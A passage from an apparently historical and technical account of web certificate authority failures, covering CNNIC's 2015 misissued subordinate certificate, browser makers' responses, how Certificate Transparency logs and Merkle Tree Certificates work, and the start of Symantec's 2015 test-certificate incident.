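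ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem in December 2013. It had signed a subordinate CA certificate for another part of the French administration, which then signed itself a further subordinate certificate and loaded it into a firewall to block its staff from websites it considered unsafe. Google again found certificates for its own domains, though it does not seem to have explained how it found them. Chrome's pins would have rejected these certificates because they chained to a public root that Google did not use.

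ANSSI revoked the certificate and destroyed it. Mozilla also blocked it, then changed Firefox to accept ANSSI's certificates only for .fr and the domains of twelve French overseas territories. Mozilla imposed this name constraint from outside, and it caused little disruption because a French government authority has little reason to sign certificates for anyone else.

### Four days in March

MCS approached CNNIC early in 2015. It was planning a cloud service and needed a certificate to test it, according to CIO's *Egyptian company says rogue Google SSL certificates were a mistake*. An Yin, the product manager for CNNIC's certificates, described the arrangement on Mozilla's security policy list, in the discussion that began with Barnes (2015), *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC*. CNNIC had never before given an outside organization a subordinate CA certificate. They signed an agreement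 for a two-week test that allowed MCS to sign certificates only for domains it had registered itself.

The certificate contained no name constraint to enforce that promise. Asked why, Gervase Markham of Mozilla gathered from CNNIC's answers that its system could not produce one, and An Yin confirmed that CNNIC was working on a fix. By its own dates the certificate was valid from 19 March to 3 April, which is 15 days. (Mozilla later gave the figure as 23 days, apparently repeating a slip made in the discussion.)

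MCS created the key pair on a Palo Alto Networks firewall with a built-in CA function, and planned to move the key to its own CA server later. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson wrote that CNNIC apparently did not know this until the incident. CNNIC had no easy way to know, since a certificate request contains the public key but no proof of where the private key is. An Yin conceded that CNNIC would have to find a way to check.

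The firewall also had an active policy that made it act as an interception proxy, like the device at Trustwave's customer, and the certificates it signed chained to CNNIC's root.

Google learned of the certificates on Friday, 20 March, the day after the test began. It blocked the MCS certificate in Chrome through a CRLSet update and alerted CNNIC and the other browser makers (Langley, 2015). On Sunday the 22nd, CNNIC replied to Google with an explanation, revoked the certificate, and told Wilson about the revocation before she asked. Google made the incident public on the 23rd in *Maintaining digital certificate security*. Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one CNNIC Intermediate Certificate* announced the same day that the certificate would be added to OneCRL, Firefox's block list.

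### How Google found out

Google most likely learned of the certificates when an MCS engineer opened a Google page in Chrome, which found no pinned key in the chain and sent Google a report. MCS said, in a report that An Yin passed on to the list, that one of its IT engineers had been browsing through the firewall with Chrome, which had reported the misuse to Google. Langley wrote only that Google "became aware" of the certificates, but he also wrote that pinning would have made Chrome on desktop computers and Firefox 33 or later reject them. CIO also attributed the discovery to pinning. Naked Security's *TLS certificate blunder revisited* said instead that Google spotted the proxy when it "showed up on the internet", but gave no evidence.

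Microsoft's list of the names on the certificates fits the first account. The list, reproduced in the DomainMondo blog post *Google, CNNIC, Unauthorized Digital Certificates for Google Domains* (2015), includes google.com, Google's Egyptian address google.com.eg, Gmail, and the domains from which Google delivers advertisements and page components. A browser in Egypt would contact roughly these domains during a few minutes of using Google's services.

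The list contains only Google's names, as one would expect if pinning was how the certificates were detected. The firewall signed certificates for whatever sites its users opened, and Langley thought that certificates for other sites probably existed. If the engineer had visited only an Egyptian newspaper and a bank, or had used a browser without pins, the certificate might well have expired on 3 April without anyone outside MCS hearing of it. Chrome also exempts private roots from the pin check, so it would have reported nothing if MCS had given its firewall a private CA, but that setup would not have been improper.

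### MCS's account

MCS called the incident a human mistake. It said that it had meant to run some tests before building a secure system for a longer-lived certificate, and that CNNIC had given it no instructions on how to store the key. It therefore stored the key on what it believed was its most secure machine, a firewall that could intercept traffic. The firewall was certified under the American FIPS standard. Peter Bowen, who took part in the discussion, looked up the certification and found that several components had passed at level 3, the level needed under the Baseline Requirements, but that the device as a whole had passed only at level 2.

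CNNIC's *Clarification on some media's claim* (2015) supported this story. CNNIC denied having issued any certificate for interception, said that MCS had used the certificates only for tests in a protected laboratory, and reserved the right to take legal action.

Some participants didn't believe the two companies' account. Charles Reiss asked whether CNNIC saw no bad faith in using a device designed to sign certificates without checking who controls the domain. Markham answered that such firewalls are legitimate as long as they use a private root. Others suspected the Chinese military, without evidence. Markham thought everything Mozilla had seen fitted the companies' account, although most of it came from CNNIC, or from MCS through CNNIC.

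An independent check would have needed the firewall's logs. Amr Farouk, the managing director of MCS, offered them on 24 March, but said he would leave the laboratory as it was for only two days, and that further testing after that might make the logs unavailable. On 26 March, An Yin wrote that CNNIC was asking MCS for the logs and browsing records and would share its findings.

The harmless account is still more plausible. It explains the certificate's short life, the engineer's use of Chrome and the ordinary set of Google names, and an attacker targeting Gmail users is unlikely to have tried the certificate on a browser known to pin Gmail's keys. But the certificate would have worked just as well for an attacker, and CNNIC had no way to tell the difference. Matt Palmer, another participant, thought an accident was in some ways worse than a deliberate act, because it meant the controls had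 failed without anybody having to work around them.

### Was it CNNIC's fault or its customer's?

Mozilla first considered repeating the remedy from the French case. Barnes, who worked on Firefox's security, proposed limiting CNNIC's roots to certain domains. He thought the penalty imposed on TurkTrust, which consisted of new procedures and another audit, would not help here because a customer was responsible for the misissuance, and better procedures at CNNIC might not have prevented it.

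Markham objected that if an authority can do nothing to stop a customer from misusing a subordinate certificate, then either Mozilla should forbid authorities to give customers such certificates, or CNNIC had done nothing wrong. He didn't accept either conclusion, so he thought an authority must be able to do something to prevent misuse.

Ryan Sleevi of Google went through the rules and found that CNNIC had broken several of them before MCS switched anything on. The Baseline Requirements called for a readiness assessment of the new subordinate CA and a key ceremony that an auditor had witnessed or reviewed on video. Mozilla's policy required CNNIC either to constrain the certificate or to disclose it and have it audited before use. CNNIC had done none of this. It had acted deliberately, whereas TurkTrust had made a technical error. Sleevi later said that CNNIC would have been in breach even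 if MCS had never put the certificate into an interception device.

After that, the proposal for name constraints lost support. It was also a poor fit in practice. By Markham's count, scans of the web had found 711 CNNIC certificates, 481 for .cn names and 203 for .com. Limiting CNNIC to Chinese domains would have cut off more than a quarter of them and still let it issue certificates as before within .cn.

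Kai Engert quoted Mozilla's letter of February 2012, which had threatened to remove roots. He wrote that he had hoped the next such case would bring the authority a heavier penalty than a limit on the domains it could issue certificates for.

### Cutting off new certificates but not old ones

Removing CNNIC's roots outright would have triggered warnings on all its customers' sites, though the customers had done nothing wrong. Naked Security pointed out that people who see warnings on sites they know soon learn to click through them. Some participants would have accepted these consequences. One wrote that if browser makers kept waiving the Baseline Requirements, they should rename them guidelines. Bowen suggested two ways to spare the existing customers, a cutoff date and a list.

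Every certificate has a field called notBefore, which gives the date from which it is valid. Under a cutoff rule, the browser rejects any CNNIC certificate with a notBefore date later than some chosen day. This takes only a few lines of code. But the authority writes the date itself, as Sleevi immediately pointed out. Suppose the cutoff is 1 April, and on 10 May somebody at CNNIC signs a certificate for google.com and enters 10 March as its date. The signature is valid, the date is before the cutoff, and nothing in the certificate shows when the signing really took place. A cutoff by date thus relies on the honesty of an authority that the browser maker has just decided not to trust. (The Chinese authority WoSign later did backdate certificates, to get round a different deadline.)

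Markham thought a threat might deter CNNIC from backdating certificates. Mozilla could announce that it would remove the root at once if it found a backdated certificate, and CNNIC's customers might then have grounds to sue. To recognize a backdated certificate, Mozilla needed to know which certificates had existed on the cutoff date, so it would ask CNNIC for a complete list and publish it.

That arrangement is good at catching backdated certificates on public websites, where scanners will find them. It is much weaker against interception proxies, the kind of misuse that started the affair. Only people on a proxy's own network see its certificates, so anyone who would check a backdated one against the list might never see it.

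An allowlist avoids the problem by ignoring the date. The browser stores a fingerprint of each existing certificate and rejects everything else under that root, including a backdated certificate signed in May or anything signed by a new subordinate CA. But the list makes each browser download larger, which adds up over many millions of downloads. Bowen counted 219 unexpired CNNIC certificates that Google had come across, and estimated that their serial numbers alone would take up about 4 kilobytes. If the authority supplies the list, a dishonest employee could add a bad certificate just before handing it over, though publishing the list lets domain owners check it for their own names.

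On 30 March, Barnes proposed one more compromise. Mozilla would remove CNNIC's roots but temporarily add CNNIC's own subordinate certificates to the root store, altered so that they could sign certificates for websites but could not create further CAs. Markham pointed out that some users had manually distrusted CNNIC's roots in their browsers, and that this change would make Firefox accept CNNIC's certificates again without telling them.

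### What the browser makers did

Google acted first. On 1 April, after a joint investigation with CNNIC, it announced in an update to Langley's post that it would remove both of CNNIC's roots from its products. Chrome would accept CNNIC's existing certificates for a limited time through a public allowlist. Google praised CNNIC's cooperation and invited it to reapply, provided it first put all its certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs. The next day, CNNIC called the decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and assured its customers that their rights would not suffer.

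Mozilla chose the cutoff, and Barnes (2015) announced a consensus for it on the mailing list. On 2 April, Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* that its products would reject any CNNIC certificate dated 1 April 2015 or later. It kept CNNIC's roots in its store so that older certificates would still be accepted. CNNIC could reapply for full inclusion, but Mozilla would remove its roots if the application failed.

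Mozilla soon replaced the cutoff with a stronger restriction, a whitelist. CNNIC gave Mozilla a list of its valid certificates, and Barnes asked, in the bug report *Restrict CNNIC to a whitelist*, for Firefox to accept only the CNNIC certificates on that list. The change went into Firefox 39. The developers did not expect to add to the list, and they planned to delete it once every certificate on it had expired or CNNIC had been readmitted. Barnes kept the request confidential at first because Mozilla did not yet have permission to publish the list.

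Microsoft's *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2015) announced on 24 March that Windows would stop trusting the MCS certificate. Microsoft continued to trust CNNIC's root. Apple made no public statement, and its security updates in early April still included the root, according to Threatpost's *Apple Leaves CNNIC Root in iOS, OSX Certificate Trust Lists*.

Apple did act in June by adding an allowlist, which its support article described as a way to "partially trust a CA by trusting only a set of certificates". The press seems to have missed the change. GreatFire.org's *Apple blocked CNNIC CA months after MITM attacks* (2015) drew attention to it later that year and complained that Microsoft was the only major browser maker that still trusted CNNIC. GreatFire.org campaigns against Chinese censorship and had wanted CNNIC out of the root stores since 2013, but its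 account of the change agrees with Apple's. Apple used an allowlist again for WoSign. Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in watchOS* describes that list as covering certificates already in public logs, so Apple did not need to take WoSign's word for which certificates existed.

For some months, then, some browsers accepted CNNIC's certificates for new websites and others rejected them. A browser maker that distrusts an authority protects only its own users, but it still puts pressure on the authority, since few site owners will pay for a certificate that fails in Chrome and Firefox.

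### Why Mozilla called it egregious

Mozilla's policy allowed it to remove an authority for "ongoing or egregious practices", and its longer document on the incident explained why CNNIC's conduct was egregious. The gravest charge was that CNNIC had departed from its certification practice statement, the document every authority must publish to describe how it operates. Mozilla relies largely on this statement when it decides whether to admit an authority. CNNIC's statement made no provision for giving subordinate CA certificates to outsiders, and its technical profile included only certificates that cannot sign others. Barnes regarded the statement as the authority's covenant with the public. If CNNIC would depart from it for a test, nobody could be sure what else it might depart from.

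CNNIC could not claim that it didn't know the rules. Mozilla quoted CNNIC's answers to four surveys. In 2012 CNNIC said it had never issued a subordinate CA certificate to a third party. In 2013 it acknowledged that deliberate misissuance could lead to the removal of all its roots, and in 2014 it listed three subordinate CAs, all of which it said it operated itself. These answers may all have been true at the time, but they did not protect Mozilla, because a survey covers only what an authority has done up to that day, and CNNIC changed its practice in 2015 without telling anyone.

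CNNIC argued that this was only a test, that a contract was enough for a test, and that it had planned to discuss outside CAs with its auditors in April. Mozilla replied that an audit might well have missed the certificate. It would have expired before the auditors arrived, auditors examine only a sample, and many might not have reported a problem with a certificate that was no longer valid.

Mozilla then compared the case with earlier ones in which a subordinate certificate had ended up in an interception device.

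| Case | How the signing power got out | Who intercepted traffic | Mozilla's penalty, apart from blocking the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, 2012 | Trustwave sold it for interception | The customer, as agreed | None, but a warning to all authorities |
| TurkTrust, 2013 | By mistake | A customer | New root on hold for about five months, extra audit |
| ANSSI, 2013 | ANSSI gave it to another part of the same organization | That part, against policy | Roots limited to French domains |
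| CNNIC, 2015 | CNNIC gave it to an outside company, against its own published practices | The customer, against its contract | No new certificates accepted |

Mozilla's definition of "egregious" deserves some suspicion because it appeared in the same document as the verdict, and the first two of its seven examples describe almost exactly what CNNIC had done. In both, an authority gives an unconstrained subordinate certificate to an outside party, in one case without vetting that party and in the other against the authority's own documented policies. But the underlying rule, to constrain such certificates or disclose them, dated from 2013, and CNNIC had confirmed in writing that it complied.

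### The complaint of unequal treatment

Peter Gutmann, the security researcher from the Trustwave debate, wrote in the thread Barnes had opened that people who had tried to keep CNNIC out of Mozilla's root store when it first applied were now using the incident as a pretext to remove it. He said other authorities had kept their roots after selling certificates to criminals and breaking the Baseline Requirements in many ways. CNNIC's action looked to him like a genuine mistake that affected one person at one company. He suggested that browsers had an informal rule against Chinese, Arab, Persian and Turkic authorities.

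Richard Wang (2015) of WoSign made a similar point on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list. He wrote that Comodo and TurkTrust had also issued wrong certificates for Google's domains, and that browser makers had not removed their roots. Some readers of Mozilla's announcement also accused Mozilla of a double standard, given what the United States was known to do on the internet.

Markham replied to Gutmann that the authorities with comparable incidents included an American one and a French one, and that he was disappointed to see such a serious accusation made without careful analysis. He also disputed some of the examples, arguing that a certificate proves who controls a domain and that an authority has no test for whether that person is honest. Sleevi told Wang to read Mozilla's document listing the factors behind the decision, and said that nationality was not among them. Wang read it and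 replied that he found it clear.

Some of the people calling for removal cared who controlled CNNIC. Daniel Micay cited software that CNNIC had distributed and Microsoft had classified as malicious, and argued that browsers should not help an authoritarian government spy on its citizens. Many commenters on Mozilla's blog who described themselves as Chinese made the same argument, often in much stronger language, and reminded Mozilla that they had warned it years earlier. Gutmann was right about these critics' motives. But Mozilla's stated reasons do not depend on those motives, and Markham had refused at the outset to act on allegations about the Chinese military.

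Trustwave kept its roots with no restriction, although it had sold its certificate for interception and its customer used it for far longer than MCS did. Judged by harm or intent, CNNIC was treated more harshly. But Trustwave had inspected its customer's premises and required hardware that would not release the key, while CNNIC had not told MCS how to store it. Trustwave also acted before Mozilla's letter of 2012, and Sleevi recalled that root programs at the time had accepted Trustwave's reading of the rules as a possible one. CNNIC broke a rule that it had acknowledged, and Mozilla had announced the penalty for doing so three years in advance. If Mozilla had not enforced that rule, no authority would have had much reason to take its next letter seriously.

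Mozilla's treatment of ANSSI is harder to defend, because that interception was deliberate and took place well after the letter. Mozilla distinguished the case on the grounds that ANSSI had kept the power within one organization and that an office further down was at fault. This difference is real, but perhaps not large enough to fully explain why Mozilla only limited ANSSI to French domains while it banned all new certificates from CNNIC. The effect on customers may have mattered as much, since a domain limit barely affected ANSSI's customers but would have cut off hundreds of CNNIC's.

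Google's decision is harder to judge than Mozilla's. The certificates named Google's own domains, Google had a long quarrel with Beijing over censorship, and it explained its removal of the roots in only a paragraph. Mozilla argued its case in public for ten days and changed its mind twice in response to objections, so outsiders can at least check its reasons against its earlier decisions.

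## Certificate Transparency, 2013 onward: public logs of what authorities sign

Key pinning exposed MCS only because an engineer happened to open a pinned site. Certificate Transparency (CT) is the system of public logs that Google told CNNIC to use before reapplying. A browser that enforces CT rejects a certificate unless somebody has submitted it for publication in a log, so the owner of any site has a chance to discover an unauthorized certificate for it.

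In *Certificate Transparency* (2013), Laurie, Langley and Kasper, all of whom worked at Google, proposed certificate logs that anyone can read and check, and whose entries are never removed. They intended browsers to eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would in effect force authorities to submit everything they signed.

### From precertificate to public entry

The browser needs to receive the log's signature with the certificate, and the authority usually embeds it in the certificate itself. The log therefore has to sign before the final certificate exists, so the authority first submits a signed draft, called a precertificate.

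1. The authority builds the certificate and adds a special field, the "poison extension", which makes ordinary software reject it. It signs the result.
2. It sends this precertificate to several logs, along with the CA certificates above it. Each log checks that the signatures lead to a root on its published list. Anyone may submit, so this check keeps out spam.
3. Each log replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is its signature over the certificate's contents and the current time. The SCT is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours.
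4. The authority takes out the poison extension, puts in the SCTs and signs the final certificate.
5. The browser does the usual chain check, then verifies the SCTs using the public keys on its built-in list of approved logs.
6. The log adds the entry to its public record. Monitors, programs that download every new entry, search it for the names they look after.

Under the 2013 standard, signing a precertificate commits the authority, and a misissued precertificate counts as a misissued certificate, so an authority can't excuse a bad entry by saying it never produced the final version. The log must also keep the whole chain up to the root, so an authority can't escape blame by submitting only part of it.

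Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires at least two SCTs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one. At least two of them must come from logs with different operators.

### How a log proves that it has not changed its record

A log operator could publish an entry and later delete it. To make that detectable without everyone keeping a full copy, each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces the whole record to one short value.

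It relies on a hash function, SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte fingerprint. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The log hashes each entry $d_i$ to get a leaf, joins neighboring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root:

$$h_i = H(\mathtt{0x00} \,\|\, d_i), \qquad \text{parent} = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

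The symbol $\|$ means joining end to end. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off an inner hash as an entry. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
              /            \
         h0123              h4567
        /     \            /     \
     h01       h23      h45       h67
     / \       / \      / \       / \
   h0   h1   h2   h3  h4   h5   h6   h7
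```

The log periodically signs the root together with the number of entries and a timestamp. This signed tree head commits the log to every entry under that root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose Google's monitor has the certificate $d_5$ and the signed root, and must check whether the log contains $d_5$. The log sends three hashes, $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. The monitor hashes $d_5$ to get $h_5$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{45}$, combines that with $h_{67}$ to get $h_{4567}$, and combines that with $h_{0123}$ to get a root. If this root equals the signed one, $d_5$ is in the tree. A log that had left $d_5$ out would need to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which the hash function makes infeasible.

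Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Say the monitor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root was the hash of $h_{0123}$ and $h_{45}$. The log sends $h_{0123}$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$. The monitor combines the first two and should get the old root. It then combines $h_{45}$ with $h_{67}$, combines $h_{0123}$ with the result, and should get the new root. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first six entries, no set of hashes would produce both roots.

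Browsers generally do none of this when they open a page. Firefox just verifies the SCTs as countersignatures, as the Mozilla engineer Dana Keeler explained in the discussion under *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). Asked about criticisms made by Eric Rescorla, formerly of Mozilla, Keeler didn't fundamentally disagree, and summarized much of the complaint as a complicated design that gives fairly weak security as deployed. Keeler added that it helped that a browser can skip the complicated part.

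### Secret or useful

Suppose again that someone at Authority B signs a certificate for google.com for use on a hotel's Wi-Fi. If that person doesn't submit it to the logs, a browser that enforces CT rejects it and the guest sees an error page. If the person does submit it, the certificate works, but within a day or so the public logs contain a google.com certificate that Google never ordered, along with B's subordinate certificate and root.

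Certificate Transparency is an even bigger obstacle for an interception proxy. To meet Chrome's requirements today, the device at Trustwave's customer would have to get SCTs for every certificate it signed, and so publish a running list of the sites it was impersonating. MCS's firewall would have needed SCTs to impersonate an Egyptian newspaper or bank, just as it would for Google. Inspection with a private CA still works, since Chrome and Firefox don't require SCTs for certificates issued under roots that the computer's owner has added.

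The logs can also reveal a bad certificate from an authority the site really uses, which pinning does not catch. Site owners who keep a list of the certificates they have ordered can compare it with the log and find the extra one.

Public timestamps also fix the weakness in the cutoff that Mozilla first used against CNNIC, because the date in an SCT comes from the log, not the authority. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), the normal way to phase out an authority is the SCTNotAfter constraint, which keeps existing certificates working and rejects those issued after the cutoff. An authority can no longer evade the cutoff by backdating a certificate, unless a log operator also falsifies the timestamp.

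All this depends on publishing the full name, which some site owners dislike because it reveals internal servers and unannounced projects. People proposed ways to hide part of the name while CT was in development. Google turned them down, explaining in *Certificate Transparency*, its guide for site owners and Chromium developers, that attackers and untrustworthy authorities could hide their certificates by the same means. (A public log of chip licenses would probably meet the same objection from chip owners.)

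### When browsers began to insist

Chrome began by requiring logging only for extended validation certificates, on 1 January 2015. An unlogged one lost its special status in the browser, but visitors saw no warning. The rule would have done little to stop an insider attacking google.com, who could use an ordinary certificate instead. It made no difference when MCS switched on its firewall that March.

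From 1 June 2016, Chrome rejected new certificates from Symantec's roots that were not publicly logged, after Symantec's staff had issued test certificates for google.com. Google meant to extend the requirement to all authorities in October 2017 but postponed it by six months, according to The SSL Store's *Chrome Delays Certificate Transparency Requirement to 2018* (2017). The final rule applied to certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Chrome began enforcing it with version 68 on 24 July 2018, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government warning to people who ran federal intranet sites.

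Apple was next to require CT, under a rule that Spann and Basile (2018) set out in *Apple Program Updates*. The rule covered certificates issued after 15 October 2018, and enforcement was to start late that year. Firefox followed more than six years later. Keeler announced on 4 February 2025 that version 135 enforced CT on desktop computers, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reported that Firefox for Android did so from version 145. Firefox takes its list of approved logs from Google.

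Until about 2018, an insider at most authorities could therefore keep a certificate out of the logs and still use it, and there were exceptions even after that. An insider whose target used Firefox could have kept using an unlogged certificate until 2025. The 2018 rules also relied on the date written in the certificate, so backdating would presumably have worked until the last genuine certificates from before the deadline expired.

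### What the logs leave to other people

A log checks only a certificate's signatures, so it accepts unauthorized certificates too. The certificate works as soon as it has its SCTs, but under the 2013 design the log may not publish the entry until the merge delay is nearly over. An attacker who needs one afternoon on a hotel network could finish before anyone could see the entry. Somebody then has to notice it and get the certificate cancelled, and Laurie and colleagues pointed out that the authority might refuse. In that case, the remedy is still the browser maker's own block list.

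Only someone who knows what a domain's owner ordered can tell whether a logged certificate is unauthorized. If a certificate for mail.example.com appears from an authority that example.com has never used, it could be an attack, or a contractor may have set up a mail server without telling anyone. Owners can run a monitor or pay a service to do it, but the logs don't send alerts, so a small business that has never heard of them gets little direct benefit. It still benefits somewhat, because an insider choosing a target usually can't find out which owners are watching.

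Breaches of the technical rules are easier for outsiders to find, because they show in the certificate itself. Google credits the logs with detecting problems at a large number of authorities, many of which had been unaware of the problems. This is good evidence that people read the logs, but it doesn't show how often a certificate with an unauthorized name would go unnoticed.

Software that doesn't demand SCTs gets no protection. According to Google's guide, products built on Chromium's code don't enforce CT by default. Google discourages their makers from turning enforcement on, because a product that updates slowly could end up with an outdated list of logs. Chrome stops enforcing CT if its list is more than 70 days old. Employers can also switch enforcement off for chosen domains on the computers they manage. An insider who knew that a target used an old browser, or an application with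 its own certificate check, could still keep an unauthorized certificate secret.

Until recently, an authority could issue unlogged certificates without breaking Chrome's rules. Chrome would reject such a certificate, but it doesn't count issuing one as misissuance. DigiCert, a large authority, let customers turn logging off until June 2026. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome's root program has required authorities to log every precertificate before they issue the matching certificate, but it only recommends logging the final certificate. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a certificate that never had a precertificate, though DigiCert tells customers that every publicly trusted certificate must be logged. The rule can't physically stop an insider from issuing an unlogged certificate, but if one for google.com now turns up on a network, the authority will find it much harder to explain as a customer's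 wish for privacy.

### A log that hides an entry

The log's operator could also be dishonest. The simplest way to help B's insider would be to sign an SCT and never add the entry. The browser would accept the SCT, since it checks only the signature.

In a more elaborate method, called a split view, the operator keeps two trees. One contains the google.com certificate, and the operator shows it to anyone who asks about the hotel guest's connection. The other omits the certificate, and the operator shows only that one to Google's monitor. Each tree yields correct inclusion proofs for its own entries, so someone who sees only one tree has no reason to be suspicious. Two people who saw different trees can discover the deception by comparing the signed tree heads they received. If no consistency proof connects the two tree heads, the operator's signatures on them prove that the log misbehaved.

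Laurie and colleagues called this comparison "gossip" and said that everyone who used the logs should take part, but left the method for a later document. A browser that asks a log for proof about one certificate also tells the log's operator which site its user is visiting, so the standard suggests asking a trusted third party instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates.

For now, the main protection is that Chrome requires SCTs from two operators, so one corrupt log isn't enough. But *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) notes that most logs belong to certificate authorities. If the insider works at an authority with an approved log, one of the two operators may be the insider's own employer. Google also tests the logs continuously. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes checks on whether certificates are included and trees are consistent, with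 engineers on rotation who aim to respond within 24 hours.

Logs have failed fairly often, though apparently by accident. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four involved inconsistent tree heads, which is what a split view would look like, and six involved SCTs for certificates that the log never added. One operator reused a log's key for a test log, another connected a test log to live data, and Ayer attributed two failures to cosmic rays. Another failure was a compromised key, probably that of the DigiCert log that Apple retired in May 2020. None of the listed causes is an attempt to hide a certificate, although Ayer could only guess at four of them. The accidents give a dishonest operator some cover, since anyone caught with a missing entry could blame the software, as honest operators have had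 to do.

### Cheaper and safer logs

Many of these accidents happened because the older logs return an SCT first and add the entry later. If something goes wrong in between, the log has signed a promise that it can't keep. Ayer recommended that no log return an SCT until it has signed and stored a tree that includes the certificate.

A newer design called Sunlight works this way. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda developed it with Let's Encrypt, a free authority that issues most of the web's certificates, and announced it in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (2024). The merge delay is effectively zero, so the attacker with one free afternoon loses the head start. The log also publishes its tree as plain files, called tiles, that ordinary web caches can store and serve. McPherrin reported that a single server could handle the incoming certificates for each of Let's Encrypt's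 three trial logs. Valsorda estimated that running another would cost about $10,000 a year. At that price, more independent organizations could afford to run logs, and an insider would find it harder to get the right two to cooperate.

Let's Encrypt has moved quickly to the new log format. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that its old logs would stop taking entries on 30 November 2025 and shut down on 28 February 2026. Chrome at first required every certificate to include at least one SCT from an old-format log. In November 2025, DeBlasio proposed dropping that condition on behalf of the Chrome team in *Discussion*, and Chrome's current policy omits it. Let's Encrypt began to favor the new logs on 27 March 2026, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, but other large authorities still mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert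 and Sectigo.

Monitors have to rewrite their software to read the new format, or they will see only part of the record. Many of the major ones had told DeBlasio they were ready. But the search service MerkleMap refused outright, calling the format a step backward in *Static Certificate Transparency*. A domain owner who relied on such a service could miss an unauthorized certificate that was in the public record.

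### Certificates that carry their own proof

Even with the new logs, the browser relies on the operator's claim that an entry exists. Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), now in development, would give the browser an inclusion proof instead. They are being developed mainly because quantum-resistant signatures are large and a certificate with two SCTs carries at least three signatures. Guarding against insiders is at most a minor reason.

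An authority using MTCs adds each new certificate to a tree of its own and signs the root, which may cover millions of certificates. The website sends the browser a short list of hashes, like the three for $d_5$, and a browser that already has a recent root can check them directly. Google wrote in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that "it is impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree".

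An authority can't issue a certificate outside a tree, but it runs the tree itself, and an insider with access to the signing key could build a second one just for the hotel guest. Whether the guest's browser accepts the second tree depends on who else has to vouch for its root. In a trial that Chrome is running with Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, Chrome's servers fetch the roots and check that they are consistent. The trial has no outside witnesses, according to slides from Transparency.dev, and it pairs every MTC with a conventional certificate as a fallback. For general use, Google plans to add cosigners, outside organizations that keep a copy of the tree and also sign its root. Ivezic (2026) reported in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple will require three cosignatures and limit the certificates to seven days.

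Chrome intends to admit organizations that already run approved CT logs first, in the first quarter of 2027, and other authorities in the third quarter. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare plans to begin issuing MTCs in the first quarter of 2027 and that its applications to four root programs were still pending in September 2026. Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to develop an MTC authority by the end of 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026).

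Google is also exploring an idea that would do more against an insider who fakes a domain check. A log entry proves that an authority signed a certificate, but not that anyone first checked who controlled the domain, and the records of that check stay inside the authority. Google would like authorities to publish lasting proof of each check that outsiders could verify. An employee could then no longer hide a missing check by typing a plausible entry into the authority's own files.

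## Symantec, 2015: staff issue test certificates for google.com

In 2015, staff at Symantec, an American security software company and one of the world's largest certificate authorities, signed a precertificate for google.com during a product test. Chrome's first logging rule had taken effect within the previous nine months and covered only extended validation certificates. The test happened to involve extended validation, so Symantec's systems sent the precertificate to the public logs, which exposed the test. Over the following weeks, the company had to admit that its staff had been issuing test certificates for other people's domains since 2009.

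### The test of 14 September

Symantec's quality-assurance (QA) team tested new features on the real signing systems, so its test certificates chained to roots that browsers trusted. The team had a tool that generated and submitted certificate requests for automated tests. According to Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015), only a limited number of privileged QA staff could use the tool, and they were supposed to request certificates only for domains Symantec owned. Apparently the tool didn't enforce the domain restriction. On 14 September, somebody used it to request a certificate for google.com and www.google.com.

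An extended validation certificate also needed approval from the authentication team, the employees who check applicants. They had a special process for internal tests, which the written policy again reserved for Symantec's own domains, but they approved the request without applying that condition. The rules on insiders call for this separation of duties, in which one team requests a certificate and another approves it. It failed here because the approvers did not properly check a colleague's request.

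At about 19:20 GMT, a Symantec CA operating under the Thawte brand signed the precertificate, which was valid for one day. Logs run by Google and DigiCert recorded it. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) report in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google found it in those logs and blocked its public key in Chrome. They had no reason to believe that any users had been at risk.

Symantec instead wrote in its report that it had "first discovered and immediately disclosed" the problem on 18 September. But in the same report it listed the steps it took "upon notification of the problem", and Google had already been discussing the matter with the company before publishing its own post on the 18th. Symantec confirmed Google's account in April 2017, when it told Mozilla that the problem was discovered on 16 September and "Externally reported".

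The discovery came from outside Symantec, which shows how little its internal controls had detected. If the QA team had been testing an ordinary certificate that day, Symantec's systems would not have logged it by default, and the practice would probably have continued.

### From 23 certificates to more than 2,700

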